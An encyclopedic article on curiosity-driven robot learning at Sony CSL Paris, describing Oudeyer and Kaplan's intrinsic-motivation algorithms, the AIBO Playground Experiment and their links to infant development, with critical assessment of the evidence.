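# Curiosity-driven robot learning at Sony CSL Paris: Oudeyer, Kaplan and the AIBO Playground Experiment

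## The laboratory, the robot dog and the first curiosity experiment

In curiosity-driven robot learning, a robot chooses what to practise by measuring its own learning, without being given a task. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan of the Sony Computer Science Laboratory (Sony CSL) in Paris built an early version between 2003 and 2007 and tried it on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold as a pet. In their best-known test, the Playground Experiment, they put an AIBO on a baby's play mat and gave it no particular task. The work belongs to developmental robotics, which studies how robots could acquire skills step by step, like infants, rather than being programmed or trained for one task, as robots usually are. Its central idea is intrinsic motivation, which in people is a drive to do something for its own sake and in a machine is a reward computed from the machine's own learning.

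### Sony CSL Paris and its two roboticists

Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher who had first studied linguistics, founded the Paris laboratory in 1996 and became its first director, according to the biographical note in his *The Wiko Revisited*. The laboratory was small. *Getting back to basics* (Yoshida and Johnson, 2004) counted seven full-time researchers and about as many assistants and doctoral students, and described the laboratory's mission as basic research first and products second. The laboratory mainly studied the origin of language, or how speakers who start with no common words come to share some. In its best-known project, which Steels recounts in *The Talking Heads experiment*, robotic agents in several cities played naming games about the scenes they saw and built up a shared vocabulary between 1999 and 2001.

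Kaplan joined the laboratory in 1997 and wrote his doctorate on the Talking Heads robots, as he recalls in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Frederic Kaplan* (2011). Oudeyer worked there from 1999 to 2007, according to his *Short Bio*. His thesis, supervised by Steels, was also about language. He simulated speakers with vocal tracts and ears, let them babble and imitate one another, and found that they settled on a shared set of sounds. In 2004 Kaplan and Oudeyer set up a developmental robotics group at the laboratory, according to La Recherche's *La jeune garde de la science* (2015).

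The group did not last long in that form. Sony stopped making AIBO in 2006, which Kaplan gives as one of his reasons for leaving for EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He first designed interactive furniture and computers for classrooms there, and he now holds the chair of digital humanities. Oudeyer moved to Bordeaux in 2007. A year later he founded Flowers, a developmental robotics team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and he still heads it.

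### AIBO as a research machine

Sony began taking orders for the second-generation AIBO, the ERS-210, in November 2000, according to Web Japan's *Sony's New Lion Robot* (2000). The robot weighed about 1.5 kilograms and had twenty motorised degrees of freedom: three in each leg, three in the head, and the rest in the mouth, ears and tail. It carried a 100,000-pixel camera, stereo microphones, an infrared distance sensor, an accelerometer, and touch switches on the chin, back and paws. A charge lasted about an hour and a half.

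Laboratories in many countries used the AIBO because, according to Ouest-France's *Les chiens-robots sont curieux et bavards* (2007), it was sturdy, full of sensors and fairly cheap. But its computing power was limited. The ERS-210 had 32 megabytes of memory, and the later ERS-7 had 64 megabytes and a 576-megahertz processor. Owners could not upgrade any of this hardware. An article in the *Special Issue on Improvements in Information Systems and Technologies* (2013) adds that the official programming tools lacked some standard functions, and that code had to be nearly flawless to avoid crashing the robot or exhausting its memory. Any learning method that ran on board in real time therefore had to use little memory and processing power.

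### The problem: who writes the rewards?

The curiosity research grew out of a failed attempt by Kaplan and his colleagues to teach AIBO the names of everyday objects. Someone would hold up a ball or a plastic cucumber, say the word, repeat this under different lighting and against different backgrounds, and then ask the robot what it saw. Kaplan remembers the work as exhausting and the answers as often wrong. When the researchers checked the recorded data, they found that the robot's camera might well have been pointing at a wall when it heard "ball". They tried using movement to direct its attention, but after a couple of years Kaplan and Oudeyer concluded that the problem was more basic than perception, because nothing in the robot's program gave it a reason to pay attention to the objects.

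The standard way to give a machine such a reason is reinforcement learning. The machine tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring it more reward over time. A person normally writes the rule that computes the reward, or gives the reward directly. The Paris laboratory knew this style of training well because it had written the software that let owners teach AIBO tricks through a form of clicker training, a method dog trainers use to mark good behaviour with a sound.

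In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Oudeyer, Kaplan and their laboratory colleague Verena Hafner explain why they did not think this could be extended to a robot that learns throughout its life. Such a robot should eventually perform thousands of tasks. Someone would have to write a reward for each task, and usually also a series of easier versions to lead the robot up to it. People are also poor judges of what is easy for a robot, so a version that looks simpler to a person may be harder for the learning algorithm.

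Infants learn without any of this. Adults arrange their surroundings, but infants choose what to play with, and may ignore an offered toy for a bunch of keys within reach. Oudeyer and colleagues infer that children generate rewards internally, and that these rewards lead them to learn skills whose uses nobody can yet foresee. A machine that learns by reinforcement can work the same way, because the critic, the component that issues the reward, can be part of the learner.

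A natural quantity for the internal critic to measure is prediction error, the difference between what the robot expected to sense after an action and what it actually sensed. If an AIBO turns its head ten degrees to the left, a lamp in its view should move to the right by a certain amount. The robot can predict this shift, turn its head, and compare the prediction with what it sees, without a human to check the result.

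### Three psychologists

Oudeyer and colleagues connect this programme to three older theories. In the 1950s psychologists tried to explain exploration as another drive like hunger, and Robert White objected in 1959. As Kaplan and Oudeyer summarise the dispute in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, hunger comes from a deficit in the body and goes away with food, whereas the general tendency to explore repairs no deficit and is never sated. White proposed instead that exploring can be rewarding in itself.

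That leaves open which situations are rewarding. Daniel Berlyne held that novelty, surprise and complexity attract, and that situations of intermediate novelty are the most rewarding. In Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, reward depends on skill, and people most enjoy activities slightly beyond their current abilities.

These theories are hard to turn into a robot design because a robot needs a number, and Oudeyer and colleagues complain that words like "novelty" and "challenge" are often vaguely defined. The theories may also have had little influence on the first design. Kaplan recalls that he and Oudeyer reached their principle by working on the engineering problem and later found that psychologists had said something similar decades before. The bibliography of their first paper on the subject is consistent with his account, since it includes Jean Piaget but none of the other three.

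### The 2003 experiment: a head, a camera and a bright spot

In that first paper, *Motivational principles for visual know-how development* (2003), Kaplan and Oudeyer asked whether an AIBO ERS-210 could learn to look at things, starting from nothing, with rewards that referred to no particular task. From each camera image, the software kept only the position of the brightest point, as two coordinates relative to the centre of the image. Two more numbers gave the head's pan (left–right) and tilt (up–down). The robot could only turn its head by some amount in each of those two directions. These four sensor readings and two motor commands made up its whole sensorimotor space, the set of all combinations of sensing and acting open to it.

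At the start, the robot had no information about how these six numbers were related. It had to discover that a command to turn changes the head's position, but only within the neck's range, and that the same command shifts the bright spot in the image by an amount that also depends on what the light is doing.

On each pass through a loop, the program generated a set of possible head movements. For each one, it used its learned predictors to simulate, several steps ahead, what the motors would do, what the sensors would read and how much reward would follow. It added up the expected rewards, carried out the movement with the highest total, and used the result to correct its predictors. Kaplan and Oudeyer tried two kinds of predictor, a small recurrent neural network and a memory of typical transitions that predicts by combining the closest stored cases. Both produced much the same behaviour,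 and they reported results for the second.

The reward drew on three kinds of quantity.

- Predictability is one minus the current prediction error: P(t) = 1 − e(t).
- Familiarity, F(t), is how often the transition the robot has just made has occurred in the recent past.
- Stability measures how close a sensor reading s is to its own recent average: 1 − |s(t) − average of s|. There is one such value for each of the four sensor readings.

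For stability, the robot's reward was simply the value itself. For predictability and familiarity it was the increase since the previous step:

reward = v(t) − v(t−1) if v has risen, and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding the level of predictability leads to different behavior from rewarding its increase. Suppose a robot can keep its head still in front of a fixed lamp, where its predictability stays at 0.97, or try a new sweep of the head, where predictability is climbing from 0.60 to 0.65. If the reward is the level, the robot gets 0.97 for staying still and 0.65 for the sweep, so it keeps still indefinitely. If the reward is the increase, it gets nothing for staying still and 0.05 for the sweep, so it tries the sweep. Once it has mastered the sweep, that reward also falls to zero and the robot has to look elsewhere. Rewarding increases in familiarity can also drive exploration, paradoxical as that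 sounds, because a movement the robot already makes all the time cannot become much more frequent, so only newer movements are rewarded.

One weakness of the formula is that it does not penalize falls in predictability. A robot could in principle let predictability drop and then collect a reward for the recovery, and random readings would produce a reward whenever predictability happened to rise. The predictors probably reduce this problem because they average over similar cases before the robot chooses, but Kaplan and Oudeyer did not test the robot with a deliberately unlearnable source.

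#### In simulation

They first tested the rewards separately, in a simulated world where a single light swung in a smooth wave, more widely from side to side than up and down.

With only the predictability reward, average predictability rose quickly and then fluctuated just below its maximum. The head swung around its central position in gradually wider movements. Kaplan and Oudeyer interpreted the fluctuations as the robot leaving movements it had mastered to try new ones. This is plausible, although a robot that earned rewards by easily regaining predictability it had just lost might produce a similar curve. With only the familiarity reward, the head stayed mostly at one end of its range for a long period, then moved to the other. By the end it had covered every possible pan position, regardless of how well the robot could predict what happened there.

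The stability rewards used the same formula but produced quite different behaviours. When the robot was rewarded for keeping its head position steady, it learned to stop moving. When it was rewarded for keeping the light's position in its image steady, staying still no longer worked because the light moved. The robot had to move its head to compensate, and after a short period of tuning it followed the light closely, although it had not been explicitly programmed to track it. It managed this sooner in the vertical direction, probably because the light travelled less far that way.

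#### Ten minutes in an office

For the real robot, Kaplan and Oudeyer combined the rewards as a weighted sum. They chose the weights so that the AIBO would attend to the various patches of light around it, following a light without getting stuck on it. Rewarding head stability would have worked against this aim, so they gave its two components a weight of zero and the other four rewards equal weights.

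They put the robot in front of an ordinary office, did nothing to control the scene, and let it run for ten minutes. All the computing ran on board. Unlike the simulated head, the real one gave inexact position readings and did not always turn by the amount commanded. The robot still learned. Light stability rose quickly and levelled off, while predictability and familiarity were still rising at the end. Head stability, which was not rewarded, fluctuated at a lower level.

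The robot's head would approach a bright patch and oscillate around it until a larger swing happened to bring a brighter patch into view. It then went back and forth between the two several times before moving on. Over the ten minutes, the robot concentrated on the right-hand side of the scene, working outwards from one heavily explored area to the patches next to it. The places where it lingered form a kind of map of the office lights, although the robot stored no such map and the pattern existed only in the head movements it had learned.

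The experiment showed that this kind of learning could run on a cheap robot with noisy sensors, but it is weak evidence for curiosity. There was only one reported run on the robot, and no comparison with a head that moved at random or with a robot that sought high predictability instead of rising predictability. The simulations had already shown that the stability reward alone produces tracking, so the increase-based rewards explain the robot's restlessness and perhaps not much else.

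The weights matter more for the larger ambition. Each of the six quantities is independent of any task and could be computed as easily for a leg or a voice as for a neck. But the designers decided which of them should count according to the behaviour they hoped to see, and they had also chosen brightness in advance as the thing to look at. Part of the reward was therefore still set by hand, though it was now only a handful of numbers. Kaplan and Oudeyer acknowledged this in a footnote, suggesting that another system might set the weights automatically, according to criteria that would themselves depend on the kind of development one wished to observe.

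In their later work they dropped familiarity and stability but kept the idea behind the predictability reward, that a robot should go where its predictions are improving. They had to change this reward before using it on the play mat, because a robot with several kinds of activity would earn it merely by switching from one it predicted badly to one it predicted well.

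## Learning progress as a reward

Oudeyer and Kaplan solved this by comparing the robot's errors only within the same kind of activity. Learning progress is the recent fall in prediction error among similar situations. It is zero both for an activity the robot has mastered, where the error has no further to fall, and for one it cannot learn, where the error stays high. Oudeyer and colleagues argue for this reward by comparing it with two simpler ones. In all three designs, the robot has a predictor and a second component that estimates how wrong the next prediction will be. The designs differ in how they turn that estimate into a reward.

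### Seeking error, seeking progress

The simplest curious robot picks the action for which it expects the largest prediction error. A large error often means there is something left to learn. Researchers in active learning, the study of how a machine should choose its own training examples, had used the same idea successfully. The rule works when everything in the environment is learnable and the noise is equally strong everywhere.

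Outside the laboratory neither condition holds. A robot that seeks prediction error will stay at any source of random noise it finds, because its predictions there never improve. Whether something can be learned also depends on the learner as well as the world. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would have to know the exact physical properties of its own body and the wall to predict it. The bounce is therefore effectively random to this robot, which keeps hitting the wall and risking damage.

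A second design rewards the fall in prediction error from one period to the next, whatever the robot was doing in each. The 2003 reward for rising predictability was of this type. The robot no longer earns rewards from noise alone or from ramming the wall, because the error stays high throughout. But it can earn them by alternating between unpredictable and predictable activities. *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, the 2004 paper that introduced Oudeyer and Kaplan's algorithm, describes a robot that bumps into walls at random and then stops to look at one. A motionless view is easy to predict, so the error drops each time the robot stops, and the robot is rewarded as if it had learned something.

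Comparing errors only between similar situations removes this reward. When the robot stands in front of the wall, it compares its error with its error the last time it stood there. Both are low, so it has made no progress. When it rams, it compares its error with its error from earlier ramming. Both are high, so again it has made no progress.

Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose a robot has three activities open to it.

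| Activity | Mean error earlier | Mean error now | Fall within the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Something it has mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Something it is learning | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

A robot rewarded for high error watches the noise. A robot rewarded for any fall in error over time gets a reward of 0.48 for switching from the noise to the activity it has mastered, four times what it would get for continuing with the activity it is still learning. Of the three robots, only the one rewarded for a fall in error within each activity chooses to continue with the activity it is still learning.

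Whether alternating between the noise and the mastered activity keeps producing a net reward depends on how the formula treats a rise in error. The 2003 reward ignored falls in predictability, so returning to the noise would carry no penalty and each round trip would add another 0.48. In the later papers, a rise in error counts as a negative reward, so the return would subtract 0.48 and cancel the gain. A robot that considers only its next reward would then move to the mastered activity and tend to stay there, which is no better for learning.

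### How Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity works

To compare similar situations, the robot must work out which situations are similar, because it starts without categories for them. At the start it has no distinction between gripping an object and calling to another robot, or even between touch-sensor and microphone channels. Oudeyer and Kaplan's algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), therefore has to build the categories while measuring progress within them.

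It does this by dividing the sensorimotor space into regions. At time t the robot has sensor readings S(t) and chooses motor values M(t), and the two together put it at one point of the space. Each point lies in exactly one region, and each region has its own predictor, called an expert. The expert predicts the next sensor readings, P(t+1). Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Discovering Communication*, a 2006 paper on the same algorithm, define the error as the squared distance between this prediction and the actual readings:

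e(t+1) = ‖S(t+1) − P(t+1)‖²

The robot adds this number to a list that belongs to the region. The list is ordered by visits to the region rather than by time steps, so two neighbouring entries may be far apart in time. Switching activities earns the robot no reward, because an error made while ramming the wall never appears on the list for standing still.

Single errors jump about, so the robot averages them. It takes the mean of the region's latest 26 errors (the current one and the 25 before it, 25 being the smoothing parameter) and the same mean as it stood 15 visits earlier. Learning progress, L, is the older mean minus the newer one:

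L(t+1) = mean error at (t+1−15) − mean error at (t+1)

Oudeyer and Kaplan call this the "inverse" of the change in error, but the minus sign in their formula shows that they mean its negative, not its reciprocal. The two windows share 11 errors, which cancel, so the measure compares the newest 15 errors with the oldest 15 from the last 41 visits. The 2004 version used the absolute error instead of the squared error, and a much longer window of 150.

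At first the whole space is a single region. When a region has collected 250 examples, the robot cuts it in two. It considers cuts at different values along each sensor or motor dimension, and chooses the one that minimises the sum of the two halves' variances in the next sensor readings, each weighted by the number of examples in that half. Each new region keeps its share of the examples and past errors, so the robot can estimate learning progress there at once. The robot spends most time where it is learning fastest, so it divides those parts of the space most finely.

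The cutting rule does not use learning progress. It separates actions with different consequences. Oudeyer and colleagues expected such actions to differ also in how well the robot could learn them. They chose the rule because it required little computation and worked in practice, and they accept that it can produce many regions that mean little to a human observer.

To choose an action, the robot samples several possible actions and finds the region each would lead to. It scores each one by the learning progress last measured in that region and carries out the one with the highest score. It sometimes picks an action at random instead, because otherwise it would never find out that a neglected region had become worth visiting. Oudeyer and colleagues say that typically 35 per cent of choices are random, but they give 15 per cent when discussing their simulation. The 2004 version used 10 per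 cent.

In the experiments, each expert simply stored its examples and predicted by looking up the nearest, so it needed no training. The cuts form a tree, so finding the right region takes only a few comparisons. Oudeyer and colleagues calculate that a robot with three million stored examples could predict in a few milliseconds on a personal computer, after about 17 comparisons and 250 distance measurements. An AIBO would need about 34 days to collect that many examples, which would fill about 230 megabytes, several times the memory of an ERS-7.

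### The toy that reacts to sound

Before using a real robot, Oudeyer and Kaplan tested IAC in a simulated room, first in the 2004 paper and in more detail in 2007. The robot was a box on two wheels. At each step it chose a speed for each wheel and a sound frequency from 0 to 1. It also tried to predict its distance from a toy, whose behaviour depended on the sound.

- From 0 to 0.33, the toy moved at random, so nothing could be learned about the distance.
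- From 0.34 to 0.66, the toy stopped. The distance then depended on how the robot drove, which was learnable but took work.
- From 0.67 to 1, the toy jumped to the robot, and the distance was always close to zero.

The robot had no information about these zones, or about the difference between a wheel and a loudspeaker. For the first 250 actions, it made all kinds of sound equally often. It then concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it. Later it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, and began to vary its wheel speeds while making them. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random.

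The tree of regions explains this order. The first split separated the sounds that brought the toy close from all the others, as one would expect from a rule that groups outcomes that vary little. Error fell steeply in this easy region, so the robot went there. The other region still mixed random movement with a stationary toy, and its error was rising. Only the robot's occasional random actions added examples to it, and without them it might never have split. Once it had enough examples to split, the robot could detect that its predictions were improving for the stationary toy but not for the randomly moving one. By then it had little left to learn in the easy region, so it moved on to the stationary toy.

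IAC contains no measure of difficulty. In Kaplan and Oudeyer's idealised example of four activities, the robot starts with the one that has the steepest learning curve and moves to the next steepest when that curve flattens. The sequence in this room looks like a progression from easy to hard because the easiest thing to learn was also the quickest.

Oudeyer and colleagues also measured how fast the robot learned. They collected a separate set of examples with the toy stationary, paused the robot's learning after every 100 actions, and tested its predictions on this set. They compared a robot using IAC with one that acted at random and one that sought the largest expected error, keeping everything else the same.

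At first the random robot did best, because a third of its sounds stopped the toy while the IAC robot was still exploring the easy zone. After about 3,000 actions, the IAC robot began to spend 85 per cent of its time with the stationary toy. In a typical run its error levelled off after about 5,000 actions, compared with about 11,000 for random choice. Over 100 repetitions, IAC reached this plateau about 2.6 times faster on average. The standard deviations were 452 actions for IAC and 561 for random choice, far too small for variation between runs to explain the gain in speed.

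Oudeyer and colleagues report that IAC also ended with better predictions, but this result is less striking. In the typical run, the error was about 0.090 with IAC and 0.096 without it, a gap smaller than the standard deviation across IAC runs (0.009).

They conclude that IAC beat both random choice and traditional active learning, by which they mean seeking error, but the statistics from 100 runs compare it only with random choice. For the error-seeking robot they show a typical curve, so the size of IAC's advantage over it is unknown, though that robot was unlikely to do well in a room where a third of the sounds produce pure noise. The comparison also omits a robot rewarded for any fall in error over time, so their case against that reward rests on reasoning, not on this experiment. The room also suited IAC because the three zones had sharp borders along a single motor dimension, where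 IAC can make its cuts.

### Schmidhuber's prior claim

The idea of rewarding improvement in prediction was more than ten years old by then. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, had first built learning systems that received a reward for prediction errors. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he pointed out that such a system will concentrate on what is inherently unpredictable when its environment is partly random. He proposed rewarding the system for expected improvements in its model of the world instead.

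In Schmidhuber's design, one neural network predicted what the environment would do, and a second, the confidence network, estimated how reliable those predictions were. Both networks learned after each experience, and the reward was the resulting change in estimated reliability for that same situation. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, then searched for actions that would bring the largest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Schmidhuber tested the design in an artificial world of 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The prediction error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search.

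Schmidhuber had identified the noise problem, proposed progress as the remedy and shown that it worked on a small scale. His system also measured each change on a single situation, so it did not compare different situations with each other. Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledge this by placing his work in the same group as their own, and Kaplan and Oudeyer credit him with one of the first computer systems for artificial curiosity. But they see several things missing from his work.

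Measuring a robot's learning progress requires a usable notion of similarity between situations. In a world of separate states, two situations are similar if they are the same state, but a robot's sensors never give exactly the same readings twice. Schmidhuber had suggested that a neural network could generalise from one situation to its neighbours. Oudeyer and colleagues doubted that this would work when learning progress changes quickly from place to place and moment to moment.

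They also objected to measuring progress by comparing predictions just before and just after a single experience. A chance fluctuation could distort the result, and a predictor that memorises each example, like the ones in IAC, would appear to make great progress on anything, because it always predicts an example better after storing it. They wrote that Schmidhuber was concerned with how fast a machine acquires knowledge, not with whether its behaviour develops through stages.

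Schmidhuber (2010) disputes much of this in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*. He notes that "Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity" recalls the "adaptive curiosity" of his own 1991 work, which already kept a learner away from both the too predictable and the too unpredictable. He argues that random fluctuations do not mislead his system, because the small changes they cause in the predictor cancel out over time. He had also reported stages in papers published between 1997 and 2002, with plots of changing behaviour much like those of the Sony group. He finds IAC's division of the space into regions interesting and thinks it might make learning more robust in certain situations, though he sees precedents for that as well.

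Schmidhuber published the central idea first. His later papers also weaken the Sony group's statement that, to their knowledge, no earlier system had been shown to develop through more than one stage. His answer to the point about memorising predictors is less convincing, because he refers to his general theory of 2006, in which the learner tests its predictor on its entire history, but says elsewhere in the same article that practical systems cannot do this often. Oudeyer and Kaplan added a way to measure progress region by region, over many visits, with a predictor simple enough for a physical robot and no list of states given in advance.

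### Looking only one step ahead

Schmidhuber's sharpest criticism is that IAC maximises only the reward expected from the next action, so the robot chooses a small reward now over any number of large ones later. Oudeyer and colleagues first state the general goal of maximising the discounted sum of future rewards, and note that any reinforcement learning method, including Q-learning, could work for this. They then explicitly restrict the robot to the next reward. Methods that handle delayed rewards add complications and biases of their own, and they wanted to be sure that the behaviour they saw came from learning progress.

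This is not a problem in the simulated room, because the robot can make any sound at any moment. It would matter for a robot that had to cross an empty floor to reach something interesting. If the robot learns nothing from the crossing itself, IAC gives it no incentive to start.

Soni and Singh, at the University of Michigan, kept the delayed rewards and simplified the curiosity instead in *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*. They put an AIBO in a play area about 1.2 metres square with a pink ball, a loudspeaker and a person. The robot could already look for the ball, walk up to it, capture it between its front legs and walk towards a sound. The researchers told it in advance which three events were interesting: getting the ball, reaching the sound, and reaching the sound with the ball.

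The first time one of these events occurred, the robot began to learn a skill for causing it, along with a model that predicted when the skill would succeed. Its intrinsic reward was proportional to the model's prediction error. Q-learning passed the value of this reward back to the actions that led to it, so the robot could learn to walk across the floor to reach a reward at the end. As the model improved, the reward shrank and the robot turned to other events. It could also use a finished skill as a single action within a more complicated one.

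Soni and Singh ran three experiments of up to half an hour in which the robot also had an outside task. It had to take the ball to the sound and then to the person, who would pat the robot on the back. In one experiment the robot learned from the pats alone, and in another it learned from the intrinsic rewards as well. With both kinds of reward, it often reached the sound without the ball at first, then lost interest in that and began bringing the ball. The extra learning did not noticeably slow it down on the outside task. In the last experiment the robot started with the skills it had learned before and soon completed the task fairly consistently. Soni and Singh show only one timeline of successes for each experiment, so it is hard to say how reliable the improvement was.

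Their robot sought prediction errors, which the Sony group argued would leave a robot stuck on noise. It avoided this because the researchers had picked three events that it could learn to bring about. If they had added an event it could not learn to predict, such as the person clapping at random, the reward for that event would not have faded.

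## Developmental stages in the Playground Experiment, and the comparison with children

In the simulated room, the robot changed its main activity only once. Infants go through many such changes in a fairly regular order, learning to roll over, then to crawl and sit, and later to stand. Oudeyer, in *Curiosity, intrinsic motivation and information seeking*, suggests that much of this order could arise without an inborn timetable. A learner that always seeks the fastest progress will leave each activity once it has mastered it. What it does next will depend on its body, its surroundings and what it has learned so far. The Playground Experiment tested whether this drive alone could take a real robot through several stages.

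### Two toys on a mat

*The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes the first version, in which an AIBO on a baby's play mat had one toy it could bite and another it could bash with a front leg. Five numbers defined each action: the pan and tilt of the head, the strength and angle of the bash, and how deeply the robot crouched to bite in the direction it was facing. The robot could turn its head while biting or bashing, but could not bite and bash at once.

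The robot could not walk or crawl, and it did not learn to on the mat. Oudeyer and his colleagues studied four-legged walking in a separate experiment, using later algorithms.

The robot sensed the results of its actions through three yes-or-no sensors, which registered whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of its head. The researchers stuck black-and-white patterns on the toys to make them easy to detect. Each action took about a second, and the robot waited for its movements to finish before choosing the next action, by which time any toy it had hit had stopped moving.

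The robot had to learn what psychologists call affordances, meaning what a particular object lets a particular body do with it. Nothing in its program linked biting to one toy and bashing to the other. Random movements would rarely reveal these links, because the robot could detect a successful bash only if it hit the right toy while facing it.

### One run, and two hundred simulated ones

Oudeyer and colleagues followed one run by plotting how often the robot used each movement, which toy it faced, and how often it succeeded. At first it made all its movements equally often. It usually had no toy in view and almost never managed to bite or bash one. Then IAC began to divide the sensorimotor space into regions, and the robot started to concentrate on one activity at a time:

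1. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
2. It bit in all directions.
3. It bashed in all directions.
4. It went back to moving its head, but now in a narrow area around one toy, so that the toy went in and out of view.
5. It bit the biteable toy, often successfully, in two separate periods.
6. It bashed the other toy, again often successfully.

Other runs with the robot differed in detail but seemed to follow a similar pattern. Each took many hours, sometimes nearly a day, so the researchers built a simulation to collect statistics. They recorded the robot's sensor readings and movements over several thousand actions, trained a program on these records to predict the result of any action, and connected IAC to this program instead of the robot. They then ran the simulated experiment 200 times.

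A run counted as a full developmental sequence if the robot began with a period of only looking around, then showed undirected biting before biting the right toy and undirected bashing before bashing the right toy. Biting and bashing could come in either order. The full sequence appeared in 34 per cent of the runs. Most runs qualified if the initial looking period was not required. In a large majority of runs, the robot also concentrated on biting before bashing.

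The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and a period of repeated successful bashing in 78 per cent. No one had written a reward for either skill. A few runs developed differently, and in one the robot bashed the right toy before it had concentrated on anything else. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this variety to that among infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit.

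### Where the order comes from

Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34 per cent high, given how many sequences were possible. But they did not calculate how often the full sequence would appear by chance, and the figures for the 200 runs include no robots that acted at random or sought large errors.

A robot acting at random would not have gone through similar stages. The researchers point out that its activity curves would have been fairly flat, with no long periods devoted to one movement. The more important omission is a comparison with an error-seeking robot. Almost everything on the mat was learnable, apart from occasional interference such as a person walking past the distance sensor, so an error-seeking robot would also have moved on from whatever it had mastered and might have gone through similar stages. The evidence that seeking learning progress works better than seeking error comes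 from the simulated room, which included unlearnable sounds.

The order of the stages also matches the number of parameters in each movement. Looking has two, biting has three and bashing has four. Oudeyer and colleagues point out this match and take it as a sign that the robot's behaviour was becoming more complex. But the designers chose the number of parameters for each movement. If they had given biting more parameters than bashing, the robot might have bashed first, and they report no runs that tested this.

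IAC itself may partly explain the step from undirected to directed movements. Because it splits the robot's experience into categories one split at a time, it is likely to separate biting from other movements before it separates biting a toy from biting the air. The designers did not program a schedule for which toy to bite or when, but the general direction of development, from coarse distinctions to fine ones, was predictable from the design.

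Another simplification limits the comparison with infants. The toys came to rest after every action, so the result of an action did not depend on what the robot had done before. Oudeyer and colleagues chose this design to make the task learnable in a reasonable time and to avoid the problem of delayed rewards. As a result, no activity on the mat was a precondition for another. The robot could have bitten the right toy with its first action if it had happened to choose the right parameters. Its stages were therefore changes in what it practised, whereas an infant cannot stand until its body and its earlier skills are ready.

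The 200 runs also shared one simulated mat, so they show how much the robot's development can vary in the same surroundings, but not whether the sequence would still appear with different toys. The simulation probably also smoothed out accidents like the passing visitor, because it based its predictions on averages of similar recorded cases.

### An "adult" robot that answers

In a second version of the experiment, Oudeyer and Kaplan asked why children learn to communicate. They proposed that children might discover communication through the same general curiosity that leads them to play with objects. They argued that two common explanations, an inborn drive to communicate and the food and comfort that communication brings, don't explain why children keep moving on to more complex language after their first successes.

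Oudeyer and Kaplan gave the AIBO two more motor channels, for the pitch and length of a sound, which made seven in all. They also added two sensors, for the pitch and length of sounds it heard. An elephant's ear to bite, a hanging soft toy to bash, and a second AIBO out of reach were on the mat. They called this second robot the "adult" and programmed it to imitate the learner's sounds in a lower voice, but only if the learner was facing it while making them.

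A typical run, lasting about half a day, had four stages.

- **Stage 0:** The robot moved at random and rarely affected anything around it.
- **Stage 1:** It used one kind of movement at a time, but without matching it to the right object. It tried to bite the adult robot, for example, and barked at the elephant's ear.
- **Stage 2:** It bit the ear and bashed the hanging toy, often successfully.
- **Stage 3:** It concentrated on making sounds towards the adult robot, which imitated them.

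Oudeyer and Kaplan report that most of their runs went from mismatched actions to the right physical actions and then to vocal exchange, though the number and order of intermediate stages varied. They had no statistics yet for this version. They say vocal exchange came late because pitch and length vary continuously, which makes them harder to predict than a yes-or-no reading from the mouth or the distance sensor.

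On this explanation, the result depended heavily on how the mat was arranged. When the learning robot made a sound towards the adult robot, it got an answer that varied in a regular way with its own voice. Sounds made in any other direction got only silence, which is easy to predict, so once the robot had mastered the toys, the adult's answers were the main thing left to learn.

Oudeyer and Kaplan anticipate the objection that they built in a channel for communication, since the only effect the robot's voice could have was to draw a reply. They agree, but answer that the robot had no information about this. Its voice was just two more unlabelled motor channels, and its camera registered the adult robot in the same way as a toy. They also accept that the exchange was a primitive vocal interaction, not language. Another objection is that their design amounts to an inborn drive to communicate.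 They reply that neither the reward nor the learning method was specific to communication, and that evolution could more easily have produced a general drive to learn.

These replies rebut the claim that the robot had a hidden instruction to talk, but they do not show that a general drive would lead to communication in less carefully arranged surroundings. The experiment shows that curiosity can be enough to produce communication when a responsive partner is present and the robot can learn how that partner responds. Oudeyer and Kaplan claim little more than this. They describe the set-up as a metaphor to help people think about development, and say they did not intend it as a model of how children develop.

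### Progress niches and the infant's first months

Kaplan and Oudeyer introduced the term "progress niche" to apply the idea to children. It means a situation that offers a learner high learning progress at a given moment. A niche depends on the learner's body, surroundings and history, so the same rattle can be a niche for one infant and not for another. A niche disappears as the learner masters it. Oudeyer and colleagues relate the term to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of activities just beyond a child's present ability that an adult can help with. They think an adult can arrange possible niches for a child, but only the child's own learning determines which of them lead to progress.

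They then used the idea to interpret the main shifts in an infant's attention during the first seven months.

| Age | What infants do | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 month | Some simple imitation, according to some researchers | The match between seeing a movement and feeling it is the easiest thing to predict |
| 1–2 months | Repeat kicks and arm movements | The effects of their own movements are easier to learn than other people's behaviour |
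| 2–4 months | Pay more attention to people | They have largely mastered their own movements, and parents make their responses regular |
| 5–7 months | Turn from people to objects | Handling objects now offers more progress |

This could explain why infants take up certain kinds of imitation at one age and drop them later. Oudeyer and colleagues also speculate that infants might first distinguish themselves, other people and objects by how predictable they are, much as IAC separates regions.

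Infants, however, turn to people before objects, whereas the robot on the second mat turned to the toys before the adult robot. The hypothesis can accommodate both orders because niches depend on the learner and its surroundings, but this flexibility makes it hard to refute. A real test would have to measure how fast an infant was improving at several activities and then predict which one the infant would choose. Oudeyer and colleagues do not claim to have done this, and they expect that many other drives also shape a child's development.

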